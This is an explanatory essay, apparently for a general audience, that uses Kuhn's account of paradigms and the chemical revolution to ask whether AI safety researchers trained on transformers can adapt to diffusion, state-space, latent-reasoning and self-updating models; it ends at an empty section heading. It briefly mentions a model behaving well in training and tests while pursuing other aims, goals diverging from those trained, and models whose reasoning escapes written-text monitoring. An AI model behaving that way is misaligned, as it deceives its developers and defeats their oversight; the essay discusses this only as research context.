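# Kuhn's Account of Scientific Change and Whether AI Safety Researchers Can Adapt to New Kinds of Model

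## Kuhn's terms and the kinds of AI model at issue

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. His *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argued that a mature science changes in two ways. Most of the time, its scientists share a framework and solve problems within it. Occasionally they replace the framework, and those with the longest careers in the old one may resist the new one for life.

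AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Researchers developed many of its current methods by working on language models that write text one small piece at a time. Other kinds of system exist, and some are on sale. If they came to dominate, other people's decisions would have changed what safety researchers study. Kuhn's account gives a reason to expect trouble, because it holds that expertise itself can make it harder to adapt to such a change.

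### Phlogiston, oxygen and Joseph Priestley

Kuhn's account starts with rival schools in a field without agreed foundations. Each writer has to rebuild the subject from the beginning, picks facts that suit their school, and spends as much effort arguing with other schools as studying nature. Kuhn's examples include chemistry before Robert Boyle and Herman Boerhaave. The rivalry usually ends when one school wins with an achievement impressive enough for the next generation to model its work on. That achievement, with the methods and standards that come with it, is a paradigm.

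For much of the eighteenth century, the phlogiston theory was chemistry's paradigm. Chemists believed that combustible bodies contain a substance, phlogiston, which escapes when they burn. The theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Every metal was supposed to be an earth combined with phlogiston, and this shared ingredient gave metals their common properties. The theory also explained why burning something in a closed vessel reduces the volume of the air, since the escaping phlogiston was supposed to spoil the air's elasticity.

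Normal science is research that extends a paradigm without questioning it. Kuhn compared its practitioners to chess players trying out moves on a problem, where a failure counts against the move but not the rules. In chemistry, many of the puzzles concerned gases. Nearly all chemists thought air was the only gas, and attributed differences between samples to impurities, until Joseph Black showed in 1756 that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) consistently differs from ordinary air. Black's successors, including the English clergyman and chemist Joseph Priestley, then collected and compared other "airs". They used phlogiston theory to design and interpret their experiments.

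Kuhn's chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* traces the discovery of oxygen. In 1774 Priestley heated red oxide of mercury, collected the gas that came off and took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775, after more tests, he decided that it was common air with less than its usual quantity of phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier, possibly helped by a hint from Priestley, made much the same mistake at first, reporting early in 1775 that the gas was "air itself entire", only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted.

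A standard test had helped mislead both men. To measure the "goodness" of a sample, a chemist mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left one volume; polluted air, or any other gas known at the time, left more. The new gas left about one volume, so both chemists called it air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried other proportions and found that with four times as much nitric oxide almost nothing remained. The test had worked well on every previously known gas, so chemists had no reason to notice that its fixed proportions relied on an assumption about which gases could exist.

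Procedures of this sort belong with what Kuhn later called exemplars. An exemplar is a solved problem from which students learn to recognise and solve similar ones, and in his 1969 postscript to the book Kuhn counted standard instruments among them. In his main example, a student who can recite Newton's second law, *f = ma*, still has to learn that for a falling body it becomes *mg = m d²s/dt²*, and for a pendulum of length *l* it becomes *mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²*. The student learns this by working problems until a new situation looks like an old one, and the skill can't be reduced to a written rule. Exemplars can also help scientists solve problems that seem very different from the original. Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water leaves a hole in a tank by treating it as Christiaan Huygens had treated a pendulum. So on Kuhn's account, the same training that kept Priestley from seeing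 oxygen is also what lets scientists approach unfamiliar problems.

An anomaly is a result that the paradigm led researchers not to expect and that resists explanation within it. One anomaly in chemistry was that some metals gain weight when roasted, although roasting was supposed to drive phlogiston out of them. Chemists had known this for centuries without worrying, partly because they did not always treat weight as the measure of how much matter a thing contains. They found more cases as they made better use of the balance, and the spread of Newton's theory of gravity made these cases harder to dismiss. Defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, or that fire particles entered the metal as phlogiston left. By the early 1770s, according to Kuhn's next chapter, *Crisis and the Emergence of Scientific Theories*, there were almost as many versions of the theory as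 there were chemists working on gases. This is a crisis in Kuhn's sense because researchers still use the paradigm but doubt it and no longer agree on what it is. Lavoisier already doubted the theory, and in 1772 he had left a sealed note with the French Academy recording that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere.

The revolution was the acceptance of Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion and the rebuilding of chemistry around it. The new theory had errors of its own. Lavoisier believed to the end of his life that oxygen was a "principle of acidity" and that the gas formed only when this principle joined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. The phlogiston theory had also explained why metals are so alike, a question that the new theory discouraged and that chemists answered again only in the twentieth century. The two sides even described the same substance differently, since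 Lavoisier saw a compound ore where Priestley saw an elementary earth. Kuhn called this lack of a common measure incommensurability. Two camps that differ over which problems matter, what counts as a solution and what their shared words refer to cannot settle their dispute by counting successes, and each partly misunderstands the other. They can still argue with and persuade each other. Most chemists did accept the oxygen theory, and Kuhn estimated that few hesitated for more than a decade.

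Historians have found that the case fits Kuhn's account less neatly. Kuhn held that the crisis came before Lavoisier's theory and was a precondition for it. *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution* dates the general sense of crisis among French chemists to the period after 1785, when Lavoisier attacked phlogiston in print as imaginary, which would mean that the rival theory helped to produce the crisis. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* goes further and contends that no theory of scientific method has managed to explain the event as most philosophers describe it. It is therefore safer to use the case to define Kuhn's terms than to prove a law of scientific change. Kuhn himself loosened the scheme in 1969, allowing that revolutions can happen without a crisis, that a revolution may involve a community of fewer than twenty-five people, and that a new instrument or law from one specialty may cause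 a crisis in another. This last possibility is closest to the position of AI safety researchers, who mostly study systems that other people design.

### What safety researchers do

AI safety researchers do several kinds of work. They train models to behave as their developers intend, for instance by having people rate a model's answers and rewarding the kind that people prefer. They test models before and after release, including by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They monitor models in use. They also try to understand models' internals, which is called interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey interpretability research in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They explain that researchers in this field are not content with watching behaviour because a model could act well in training and in tests while pursuing other aims, and behavioural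 methods are not robust against that. Their guiding question is whether understanding how models work makes them any safer.

These activities depend on a model's design to very different degrees. A tester who types questions and grades the model's answers needs to know little about how it produces them, while a researcher who traces a behaviour to particular parts of a network needs to know a great deal about how the network works.

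### The model classes

The systems at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by numbers called weights that are set during training. In this report, a model class is a family of systems that share an architecture or a way of generating and reasoning. The classes overlap because some are defined by how engineers wire the network and others by how it learns or produces its output.

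A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, often a game or simulation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Developers now also use reinforcement learning as one stage of training language models, which differ greatly from game-playing agents.

Convolutional networks process images by sliding small filters across them. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how layers near the input pick out lines, curves and colours, which later layers combine into windows, doors and street signs. Interpretability researchers confirmed the general pattern in 2014 by visualising the filters of AlexNet, a convolutional network.

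Most current language models are based on the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its attention mechanism estimates how relevant each token is to every other token, which lets the model identify what "it" refers to in a sentence. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts require a lot of computation.

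Recurrent networks avoid this problem by reading one token at a time and keeping a running summary of fixed size. State-space models are newer and related. In their simplest form, the summary *h* at step *t* is *hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ*, where *x* is the input and *A* and *B* are learned matrices. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand in the mid-2010s found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

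Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. A diffusion language model instead starts with noise and refines many tokens at once until the text is readable. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) starts with the simplest variety, in which the noise consists of blanks, or masked tokens. During training, the network learns to fill in words that the developer has masked. To write new text, it starts with a fully masked passage and fills it in over several rounds. The network is often a transformer, so researchers who move to diffusion models may still be able to use some of what they know about transformers.

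Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and a person or a second program can read it. A latent-reasoning model does some or all of this reasoning in vectors of numbers that it never turns into text.

The last kind is a system that keeps learning after deployment. An ordinary model's weights are fixed once its developer releases it. A chat assistant can remember a user without changing its weights, by storing notes and inserting them into later prompts. A system that kept adjusting its own weights would pose a different safety problem, because the system in use would no longer be quite the one that was tested.

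### What is in use, and what outsiders can know

In October 2026 most language models were still autoregressive, meaning that they write token by token (Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*). Mercury 3, which the Californian company Inception released on 19 October, is instead a diffusion model. By Inception's own figures, which no outside group had tested when Constantin wrote, it produces more than 1,000 tokens a second and outscores OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times faster. Those two are their makers' fast, cheap models, not their flagships. Diffusion models have therefore reached paying customers, in uses such as customer support and tutoring, but have not yet displaced autoregressive models at the top of the market.

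Tech Times' *Google's DiffusionGemma Generates Text 4x Faster* (2026) describes an experimental model from Google that has 26 billion weights and refines 256 tokens at a time. Google published the weights in June 2026, so anyone with suitable hardware can study the model's internals.

The other alternatives are harder to classify. Some commercial models combine state-space layers with attention layers, as IBM's Granite 4.0 family has done since October 2025. The best-known latent-reasoning system, Coconut, was a research prototype that a team including Meta researchers described in December 2024. Researchers have long studied models that keep updating their weights after release, but few if any leading chatbots openly work this way.

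The word "openly" matters because companies say little about how their best models work. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 identified the model as a transformer but withheld its size and the details of its architecture. Similarly, Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, the announcement of Mercury 3, describes the model as more than 40 times larger than Mercury 1 but gives no absolute figure. A company could add latent reasoning or state-space layers to a product, and its customers might not be able to tell. One of Inception's early customers called Mercury 3 "a drop-in swap" for the model it had used before. An outside tester could likewise send the new model the old questions, but an outside interpretability researcher would have no access to the model's internals.

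Dhar applies Kuhn's vocabulary to AI as a whole and counts four paradigms since the 1960s, from hand-written rules to large pre-trained models. These are technological paradigms, or ways of building machines, and a change in how machines are built is not automatically a revolution among safety researchers. Whether those researchers have a paradigm at all is disputed. The practical question, which does not depend on that dispute, is whether people who became skilled on one class of model can do good safety work on another, and how quickly.

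"Good" work has to mean work that finds or prevents real faults in the new system, since a researcher can publish on a new class of model while using a test that, like Priestley's, no longer measures what it used to. The answer may also differ for individuals and for the field, because a field can adapt by recruiting newcomers even if its veterans do not adapt. The decade that the chemists took would be too long here, because customers are already using Mercury 3 and Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the open problems of interpretability.

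## What Kuhn's account predicts about established researchers

Kuhn's remarks on experienced scientists are scattered through *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* and its postscript, a 1959 lecture and some late essays. Five claims in these texts are definite enough to test on AI safety researchers who encounter a new kind of model.

One difference from chemistry affects all five. Priestley could deny that oxygen was a separate gas, but a safety researcher cannot deny that diffusion language models exist, because companies sell them. The researcher can only deny that such models matter much or that they need new methods. Kuhn called a scientist's change of paradigm a conversion. Here, a conversion would change which problems and methods a researcher takes seriously, not what they believe about nature.

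### 1. Skill carries over as far as new problems resemble old ones

Science students regularly report that they understood a textbook chapter perfectly but could not solve the problems at the end. Kuhn took this as a sign that students learn from exemplars and not from rules alone. He added that many working scientists talk well about the hypotheses behind their current research but are little better than laypeople at describing the foundations of their field. One law of eighteenth-century mechanics was "Actual descent equals potential ascent". A physics student today knows all those words, but the sentence is almost useless to anyone who has not worked through examples of what counts as a descent or an ascent.

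If skill depends on exemplars, it should carry over to problems that resemble the old ones, and it may mislead where the resemblance is false. Kuhn's example is the discovery of nuclear fission. Scientists who bombarded uranium in the 1930s thought they knew what to expect, and chose chemical tests aimed mainly at heavy elements. One of the main products was barium, which is far lighter. After almost five years of such experiments, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that as chemists they ought to rename their products barium, lanthanum and cerium, but that as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet bring themselves to contradict all previous experience in nuclear physics.

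A psychological experiment that Kuhn admired suggests how people recover from such mistakes. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people a series of playing cards, some of them altered, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures people confidently named the altered cards as normal ones. At longer exposures they hesitated, and then most saw what was wrong. After two or three altered cards they had little trouble with the rest. A few people never adjusted, and even at forty times the average exposure needed to recognise normal cards, viewers misidentified more than 10 per cent of the altered ones. The experiment is only an analogy, because recognising a card takes seconds and learning a research skill takes years, but it suggests that the first surprise may be much harder than later ones.

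Diffusion language models offer a test, because they are only partly new to a transformer specialist. Someone skilled at tracing behaviour through attention should find much of that skill useful on diffusion models that contain a transformer, but have more trouble explaining the order in which the model finalizes its words. The prediction gains support if researchers perform worse as problems become less similar to their old ones, and if their errors cluster where the new system looks familiar but works differently. It fails if experienced researchers do no better than equally able beginners on closely similar problems, or if similarity does not affect their performance. Someone has to rate the similarity beforehand, because it is easy to find a resemblance once a method has worked.

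### 2. Innovators are young or new to the field, and the longest-committed convert last

Kuhn wrote that the inventors of a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field". He thought they could more easily see that the old rules no longer worked because they had little practice under them. He admitted in a footnote that this generalization was a cliché and badly needed systematic study. Inexperience alone is not enough on his account, because the innovators had also concentrated intensely on the problems causing the crisis.

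Scientists can take a long time to accept a new paradigm. Copernicus's astronomy made few converts for almost a century after his death. Newton's work took more than fifty years to win general acceptance on the European continent. Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and was counting on young ones. The physicist Max Planck, looking back on his career, remarked that a new scientific truth wins less because its opponents are persuaded than because they eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar with it".

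Kuhn quoted both men but disagreed with the usual reading of them, that scientists are only human and cannot always admit a mistake. He thought nobody had proved the holdouts wrong, because proof cannot settle a dispute between paradigms. They resisted because they were sure the old paradigm would eventually solve its problems, and without that confidence they could not have done normal science. He also claimed less than Planck did. Some scientists, particularly older and more experienced ones, may hold out indefinitely, but most of them "can be reached in one way or another". Later researchers have checked Planck's stronger version against publication records.

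In the postscript, Kuhn adds that some physicists who first met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age were fully persuaded by the new theory but never felt at home in it. He compares them to foreigners who can get by in a country only because natives already live there. A safety researcher might similarly accept that latent-reasoning models matter, and publish on them, while still designing each study as if the model wrote its reasoning down.

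On this account, how readily researchers adapt depends on how long they have worked within a paradigm, and age is only a rough guide to that. A fifty-year-old physicist who joined AI safety last year is new, while a thirty-year-old who has worked on transformers for eight years is established. Two findings would support the prediction: that recent arrivals produce more than their share of the first useful methods for a new model class, and that, among otherwise similar researchers, those with more years on transformers move to the new class later and do weaker work when they first move. The prediction fails if established researchers move just as readily and contribute just as much. Any count has to allow for the size of each group, because in a fast-growing field newcomers would produce most of the new methods even if experience made no difference.

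### 3. Researchers leave a failing approach only when they have another

Scientists may lose faith in a paradigm long before they give it up. Kuhn held that they give it up only when a rival is available, and that they judge by comparing both paradigms with nature and with each other. His example of scientists' patience with a failed prediction is the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory predicted only half of the perigee's observed motion. A few people suggested changing the law of gravity, but nobody took them very seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics and that the law could stand.

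The reasoning is partly practical, because a scientist who drops a paradigm without a replacement has no agreed problems to work on and no tools for solving them. Wolfgang Pauli's letters show what that can feel like. In the months before Werner Heisenberg's 1925 paper on quantum mechanics, Pauli wrote that physics had become too difficult for him and that he wished he had been a film comedian. Less than five months later he wrote that Heisenberg's work had given him hope again, although it had not yet solved the riddle. According to Kuhn, scientists require a new paradigm to solve a recognised problem that nothing else can solve and to keep most of the old paradigm's ability to solve problems, though early supporters have to take much of this on faith.

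The claim could become true by definition. Kuhn wrote that rejecting a paradigm without replacing it is rejecting science itself, so anyone who did this would no longer count as a scientist and couldn't be a counterexample. A fair test therefore has to define the failing method and its possible replacements in advance. Suppose that a technique for interpreting transformers gives poor results on state-space models. If Kuhn was right, its users will keep adjusting it, or keep applying it to transformers, until someone offers another technique for the same purpose, and many will then switch within a short time. He was wrong if many of them drop the technique with nothing to replace it and still go on doing safety research. Some may instead move to a different kind of work, such as behavioural testing, so the study's designers should decide beforehand whether that counts as having an alternative.

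### 4. The two sides disagree about what counts as a problem or a solution

Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his dynamics because it did not explain what causes gravity, which the theories of Aristotle and Descartes had tried to do. After his theory won, physicists stopped asking the question. Incommensurability makes such disputes hard to settle. In the chapter that compares scientific with political revolutions, Kuhn points out that each group uses its own paradigm to argue for that paradigm. Such an argument can persuade people by showing them what research would be like if they adopted the paradigm, but it cannot compel anyone who rejects its premises. Kuhn writes that there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community".

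Rival camps can also misunderstand each other because they use the same words with different meanings. Some people called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved. Kuhn thought they were not simply wrong, since part of what they meant by "earth" was something that does not move. In the postscript, he corrects critics who took him to mean that rival camps cannot communicate at all. The two sides still share their everyday language and most of their scientific language. They can find the words they use differently and learn to translate, although most people find this threatening. Each side can usually also produce a few results that the other understands but cannot explain.

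Safety researchers could have a dispute of this kind about monitoring. Those who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning might say that nobody can monitor a latent-reasoning model, because there is nothing to read. Others, who train detectors on the model's internal vectors, might say they already do. More data would not settle this, because the two groups would disagree about what monitoring is. The prediction gains support if such disputes continue after both sides have seen the same results, and if each side's methods pass its own tests but fail the other's. It fails if the disputes usually end once someone runs an experiment that both sides agreed on beforehand. Ordinary disagreements about facts or forecasts are not evidence either way. Unlike Priestley and Lavoisier, safety researchers can also plant a known fault in a model and see whose method finds it, which would give a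 result that both sides could describe in the same words.

### 5. A community may split instead of converting

Kuhn used a story to show that specialists who share a theory may have learned it from different examples. An investigator asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because helium behaves like a molecule in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. Similarly, all physical scientists learn the laws of quantum mechanics, but they go on to study different applications. A change in the laws would be a revolution for all of them, while a change in one application might be a revolution only for the people who work on it.

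The last chapter of the book compares science to biological evolution, which has no goal but produces ever more specialised forms. Kuhn noted there that a revolution often narrows a community's interests and weakens its contact with other groups. He later gave this idea much more weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes his late move from a historical to an evolutionary philosophy of science as a paradigm shift of his own. In his 1990 lecture "The Road since *Structure*", he suggested that a revolution usually leaves more specialties than there were before, and that incommensurability then helps to keep them apart, much as barriers to interbreeding keep species apart.

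This may be the most likely of the five outcomes for AI safety. Autoregressive and diffusion models are both on sale, so a specialist in one need not convert to the other. Signs of a split would be separate groups that have their own tests and meetings and seldom cite each other. Kuhn suggested that a shift in the literature scientists cite might reveal a revolution. The prediction fails if the same people work on both model classes with largely the same tools, or if the whole field moves together.

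A split between specialties is easy to confuse with resistance. A transformer specialist who leaves diffusion models to colleagues because those models need different methods has accepted the change, unlike one who insists that the old tests are good enough for every model. A study that recorded only research topics would count both as holdouts.

### Why Kuhn thought resistance useful

Kuhn thought that science needs this resistance, despite its obvious drawbacks. Scientists who know precisely what to expect are the most likely to notice when something goes wrong, and they learn this by working for years within one paradigm. If they gave up at the first difficulty, they would waste effort on false alarms such as the motion of the moon's perigee. By persisting, they push the paradigm to its limits, so that when it does fail, they can see clearly that it has failed and where. Kuhn compared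 changing paradigms to retooling a factory, which is too expensive to do without good reason.

Kuhn had made a similar argument in "The Essential Tension", a talk at a 1959 conference in Utah on identifying creative scientists. Psychologists there praised divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in many directions. Kuhn replied that scientists also need convergent thinking, the discipline of working within a tradition. In a passage quoted on the website Art & Organism, he argues that work within a deeply ingrained tradition produces more tradition-breaking discoveries than other work does, because it is better at isolating the source of trouble.

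Scientists weigh the same values differently, so some take a risk on a new idea while others stay with the old one, and the community does not commit entirely to either. Kuhn observed that science would stop if every scientist treated every anomaly as a crisis, and that there would be few or no revolutions if nobody ever did.

Established transformer researchers may be the slowest to invent methods for a new model class and also the best at noticing that an old method has stopped working. A safety team that replaced all its veterans would lose that ability.

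Some of the benefits, however, depend on conditions that AI safety may not meet. Wray (2024), in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science*, points out that Kuhn's argument about tradition and innovation assumed individuals working within isolated disciplines. Kuhn also assumed plenty of time, writing that rigidity harms only the individual scientist, "given a generation in which to effect the change". Physicists could leave the moon's perigee unexplained for sixty years without hurting anyone. If safety researchers stay too long with a test that no longer works, some of the harm falls on the people who use the system.

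### The critics and Kuhn's replies

The best-known early objections to Kuhn appeared in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which grew out of a 1965 conference in London. Kuhn's opening essay compared his views with those of Karl Popper, the philosopher who chaired the conference. Popper held that scientists should propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. In his reply, "Normal Science and its Dangers", Popper agreed that normal science exists and said he was sorry for the people who do it. He thought their teachers had trained them to apply techniques without asking why, and that the spread of this attitude endangered science and even civilisation.

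Kuhn had already argued in the book that scientists cannot work as Popper wanted. Every theory fails to fit some results, so if any misfit were enough to refute a theory, scientists would always have to reject every theory. If only a serious misfit is enough, scientists need a measure of seriousness, and Popper had given no workable one. As for the dangers of normal science, Kuhn was recommending it as well as describing it. He thought that a community that argued constantly about its foundations would never reach the detailed problems where theories fail.

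Popper's complaint is mainly about how scientists should behave, so it does not count against Kuhn's predictions about skill, career stage and alternatives, which describe how they do behave. The two men did disagree about the facts of communication, because Popper believed that people can break out of their intellectual framework whenever they try. Kuhn's remarks on translation in the postscript narrow this disagreement, leaving him with the modest claim that people with different frameworks understand each other slowly and partially. Popper's view also suggests that if uncritical training is what makes researchers rigid, red-teamers, whose job is to attack assumptions, should adapt more easily than equally experienced colleagues.

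Margaret Masterman, who led a group in Cambridge that studied language and computing, was much more sympathetic, but she still counted more than twenty senses of "paradigm" in the book. Kuhn replied that most of them were inconsistencies of style, but he conceded that he had used the word for two different things. One is everything a scientific community shares, including its laws, models and values, which he renamed the "disciplinary matrix". The other is the exemplar. He also admitted that his definition was circular, since he had defined a paradigm as what a community shares and a community as the people who share a paradigm. He proposed to fix this by identifying the community first, from the conferences its members attend, the drafts they exchange and the work they cite.

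After this clarification, the prediction about skill is the safest of the five. It depends only on exemplars, the worked examples that safety researchers can learn from even if they share no theory. The prediction about career stage requires little more than long practice with those examples. The other three are less safe because they assume a shared approach that can fail, or camps that an observer can tell apart. Anyone testing them should follow Kuhn's advice and identify the groups before asking what their members believe.

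Imre Lakatos, one of the volume's editors, objected that a single framework seldom dominates a science. He saw the history of science as a competition between research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its supporters protect and other assumptions that they are willing to adjust. A programme is progressive while it correctly predicts new facts, and it degenerates when its supporters only patch it to fit facts already known. Kuhn answered that the hard core, work on the adjustable assumptions and the degenerating phase closely matched his own paradigm, normal science and crisis. Lakatos also complained that Kuhn had made scientific change irrational, a matter of "mob psychology". Kuhn replied that accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness are good reasons for choosing a theory, but that reasonable people can weigh them differently.

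Kuhn's answer about rival schools is less convincing. Critics had pointed out that scientists argued for centuries about the nature of matter. Kuhn replied that until about 1920 no one community had made matter its special subject, and that nineteenth-century chemists could all accept the law of constant proportions while disagreeing about whether atoms exist. He accepted that a science may contain rival schools but said that they are rare and that their competition usually ends quickly. Kiasari (2025), in *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, objects that Kuhn never defined "rare" or "quickly", so no example could count against his claim. Kiasari gives an example from AI, where some deep-learning researchers rely on making models larger and others on building helpful assumptions into their design. One example cannot show how common rival schools are, but the complaint about the vague terms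 is fair.

Lakatos's objection most weakens the prediction about alternatives. If rival programmes are always available, researchers can leave a failing one at any time, and they should leave gradually as its record gets worse. Kuhn's account implies that they stay until a workable replacement appears and then leave at about the same time. The dates on which people switched methods could show whether Kuhn or Lakatos was right. The objection doesn't undermine the prediction about career stage, because Lakatos accepted that a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as they are honest about its record.

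Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who compared the growth of ideas to natural selection, thought that Kuhn had drawn too sharp a line between normal science and revolution. Geologists had once explained the earth's history by a few great catastrophes. As they recognised more and smaller ones, the contrast with gradual change faded, and Toulmin expected the contrast between scientific revolutions and normal science to fade too. Kuhn replied that revolutions can be small, and that whether a change is revolutionary depends on who experiences it. Astronomers could treat X-rays simply as an addition to knowledge. But the discovery, which Lord Kelvin at first called a hoax, meant that physicists who worked with cathode-ray tubes might have been producing X-rays for years without knowing it and would have to repeat finished experiments.

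The prediction about skill fits gradual change well, since resemblance is a matter of degree. So does the prediction about splitting, and Kuhn's late comparison with the origin of species brought him closer to Toulmin. The predictions about career stage and communication are less secure. Kuhn insisted that a scientist cannot cross from one paradigm to another "a step at a time". If Toulmin was right, veterans could do that. They might start with diffusion models that contain a transformer, whose parts they already know, and later move to systems that share less with the old ones. At each stage they would still share enough vocabulary with their colleagues to compare results. Long experience would then be a serious handicap only when a new model class arrived without such intermediate steps, or faster than people could take them.

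## Whether AI safety has a paradigm that a new architecture could overturn

Kuhn's predictions about veterans assume that the veterans have a paradigm to give up. Many AI safety researchers say their field has none. If they are right, a new kind of model could not cause a Kuhnian revolution there, though it could still make years of work useless.

### The claim that alignment is pre-paradigmatic

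People who say AI safety has no paradigm are usually talking about alignment, the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* gives the common version of the claim, that researchers have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods for making progress. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. The group adds that researchers broadly agree on which problems need a paradigm, and that many of its own projects therefore consist of looking for definitions. This is milder than the condition Kuhn described, in which rival schools could not even agree on which facts to collect.

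Eleni Angelou developed the claim further in a paper for a graduate seminar in the philosophy of science. She saw three difficulties in alignment as it stood in 2022. All research agendas looked about equally promising, so nobody could narrow the search. Researchers admitted they were confused about basic matters, and John Wentworth made sorting out "our fundamental confusions about agency" the first step of his plan. The field also lacked the institutions that Kuhn associated with a new discipline, such as specialist journals, regular conferences and professorships. By one estimate, only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI safety.

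Angelou wants alignment to reach normal science, which she considers a requirement for solving the problem. She compares alignment researchers to alchemists and suggests that finding "alignment's phlogiston" would bring them closer to finding its oxygen. Phlogiston theory was wrong, but it gave chemists expectations, and a result is an anomaly only if it violates an expectation. She adds that history offers no simple recipe for reaching normal science. Some of her evidence is out of date, since interpretability, at least, now has enough published work for a survey like that of Barez and colleagues, which lists open problems. *It's not what you don't know that kills you* also defends the label, but cautions that people working on a problem tend to feel that it is unique, and that a comparison with earlier episodes in science might correct them.

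Adam Shimi explained what the missing paradigm would do by comparing alignment with complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computation requires. Readers of a new complexity paper don't need to know who wrote it, because it usually proves one of a few familiar kinds of result, but readers of a new alignment post often have to guess from the author's name which school's assumptions apply.

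Shimi nevertheless opposed choosing a single paradigm. A paradigm built around an abstract idea such as agency might take decades to mature, and one that settled in advance what AI systems will look like and what good behaviour means would commit everyone to assumptions that nobody can yet justify. He preferred to split the task "make AIs well-behaved" into parts. Some researchers would study what "AIs" will be, others would study what "well-behaved" should mean, and others would look for solutions based on provisional answers to both. Several paradigms could then exist side by side. A reader objected that this was still an attempt to make the field paradigmatic, though a flexible one, and Shimi largely agreed.

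Thomas Kwa thought that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic often draw the wrong lesson from Kuhn. Wentworth had advised researchers in such a field to work hard at explaining their assumptions and tools to one another. Kwa replied that a paradigm emerges when one approach solves problems that the whole group already considers urgent, not when everyone settles on an average of their assumptions. He therefore suggested finding out which problems matter to researchers in five different camps, then working on those problems with one's own methods. Kwa's view is closer to what Kuhn wrote, and outsiders can apply it by checking whether any result has impressed all five camps.

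A contributor to the same forum discussions thought that alignment researchers overrated Kuhn's scheme, because Kuhn wrote mainly about sciences that aim at discovery, while AI safety aims to build a superintelligent system that is good for humanity. On this view, safety researchers mostly agree about their goal but are confused about how to reach it, whereas physicists from different schools may disagree about what counts as an explanation. The contributor thought that complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme were a better guide. They expected Kuhn's scheme to become more useful as researchers learned to measure properties such as misalignment, and thought that it suited interpretability better than the rest of alignment because interpretability researchers have real systems to study. Lee Sharkey, who works on interpretability, has argued that it already has a paradigm.

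The agreement about ends seems weak, however. Apollo's engineers could tell whether the astronauts had come back, whereas Shimi complained that nobody has settled what "well-behaved" means. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, says, partly joking, that practically everyone in the field thinks many of the others are pursuing projects that would make matters worse if they succeeded. Even so, people who fear one another's success do not share a standard for what counts as a solution, which is one of the main things a paradigm provides.

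The label may also be uncommon outside these forums. One alignment researcher who reads widely elsewhere reported almost never seeing it there.

### What researchers would have to unlearn

If Dovetail and Angelou are right, established researchers have little to unlearn. They share no theory of what to expect from a new model, so it cannot produce an anomaly for the whole field, and nobody has to convert from one paradigm to another. But they also have little agreed skill to carry over and no set of standard problems to teach newcomers, and each school can interpret the new system as proof of what it already believed. The habits that individual researchers had formed on worked examples would still matter.

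Shimi's scheme suggests that after a change of architecture, researchers who study what "well-behaved" means could carry on, while those who design solutions for one kind of system might have to start again. He admits that the parts of his scheme are not independent. One of his examples is inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may acquire goals other than those its developers trained it towards. The problem makes sense only if developers produce AI systems by gradual search, as they do when they train neural networks. A change in how they make AI could therefore also remove part of what researchers mean by good behaviour.

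Kwa's reading implies that frequent changes of model class could keep the field pre-paradigmatic. New models might replace the systems an approach was designed for before that approach had solved any problem the other camps cared about.

The comparison with engineering is more hopeful, because engineers expect to change tools. A mechanical engineer in one of the forum discussions said that the hard part of developing something new, such as a surgical robot, is usually working out the requirements, for instance which instruments it must hold and how far it must move. Safety researchers who know what an AI system must never do could apply that knowledge to any architecture, although they would lose the benefit of their experience with the old one.

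One forum participant first wanted alignment to become paradigmatic, then decided that it should instead become good at replacing its paradigms. The participant suspected that people who already have a paradigm may resist change more than people who have none. Kuhn predicted this too, and here it is a reason not to rush into adopting a paradigm.

AI safety is too broad a field for this question to have a single answer. Researchers who study how the parts of a transformer produce its behaviour have shared tools, standard problems and a large literature, so they have the most to unlearn but also the most skills to carry over. Specialists in agent foundations have few methods that depend on transformers, so a new architecture might hardly affect them.

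### Gauthier's paradigmatic gap

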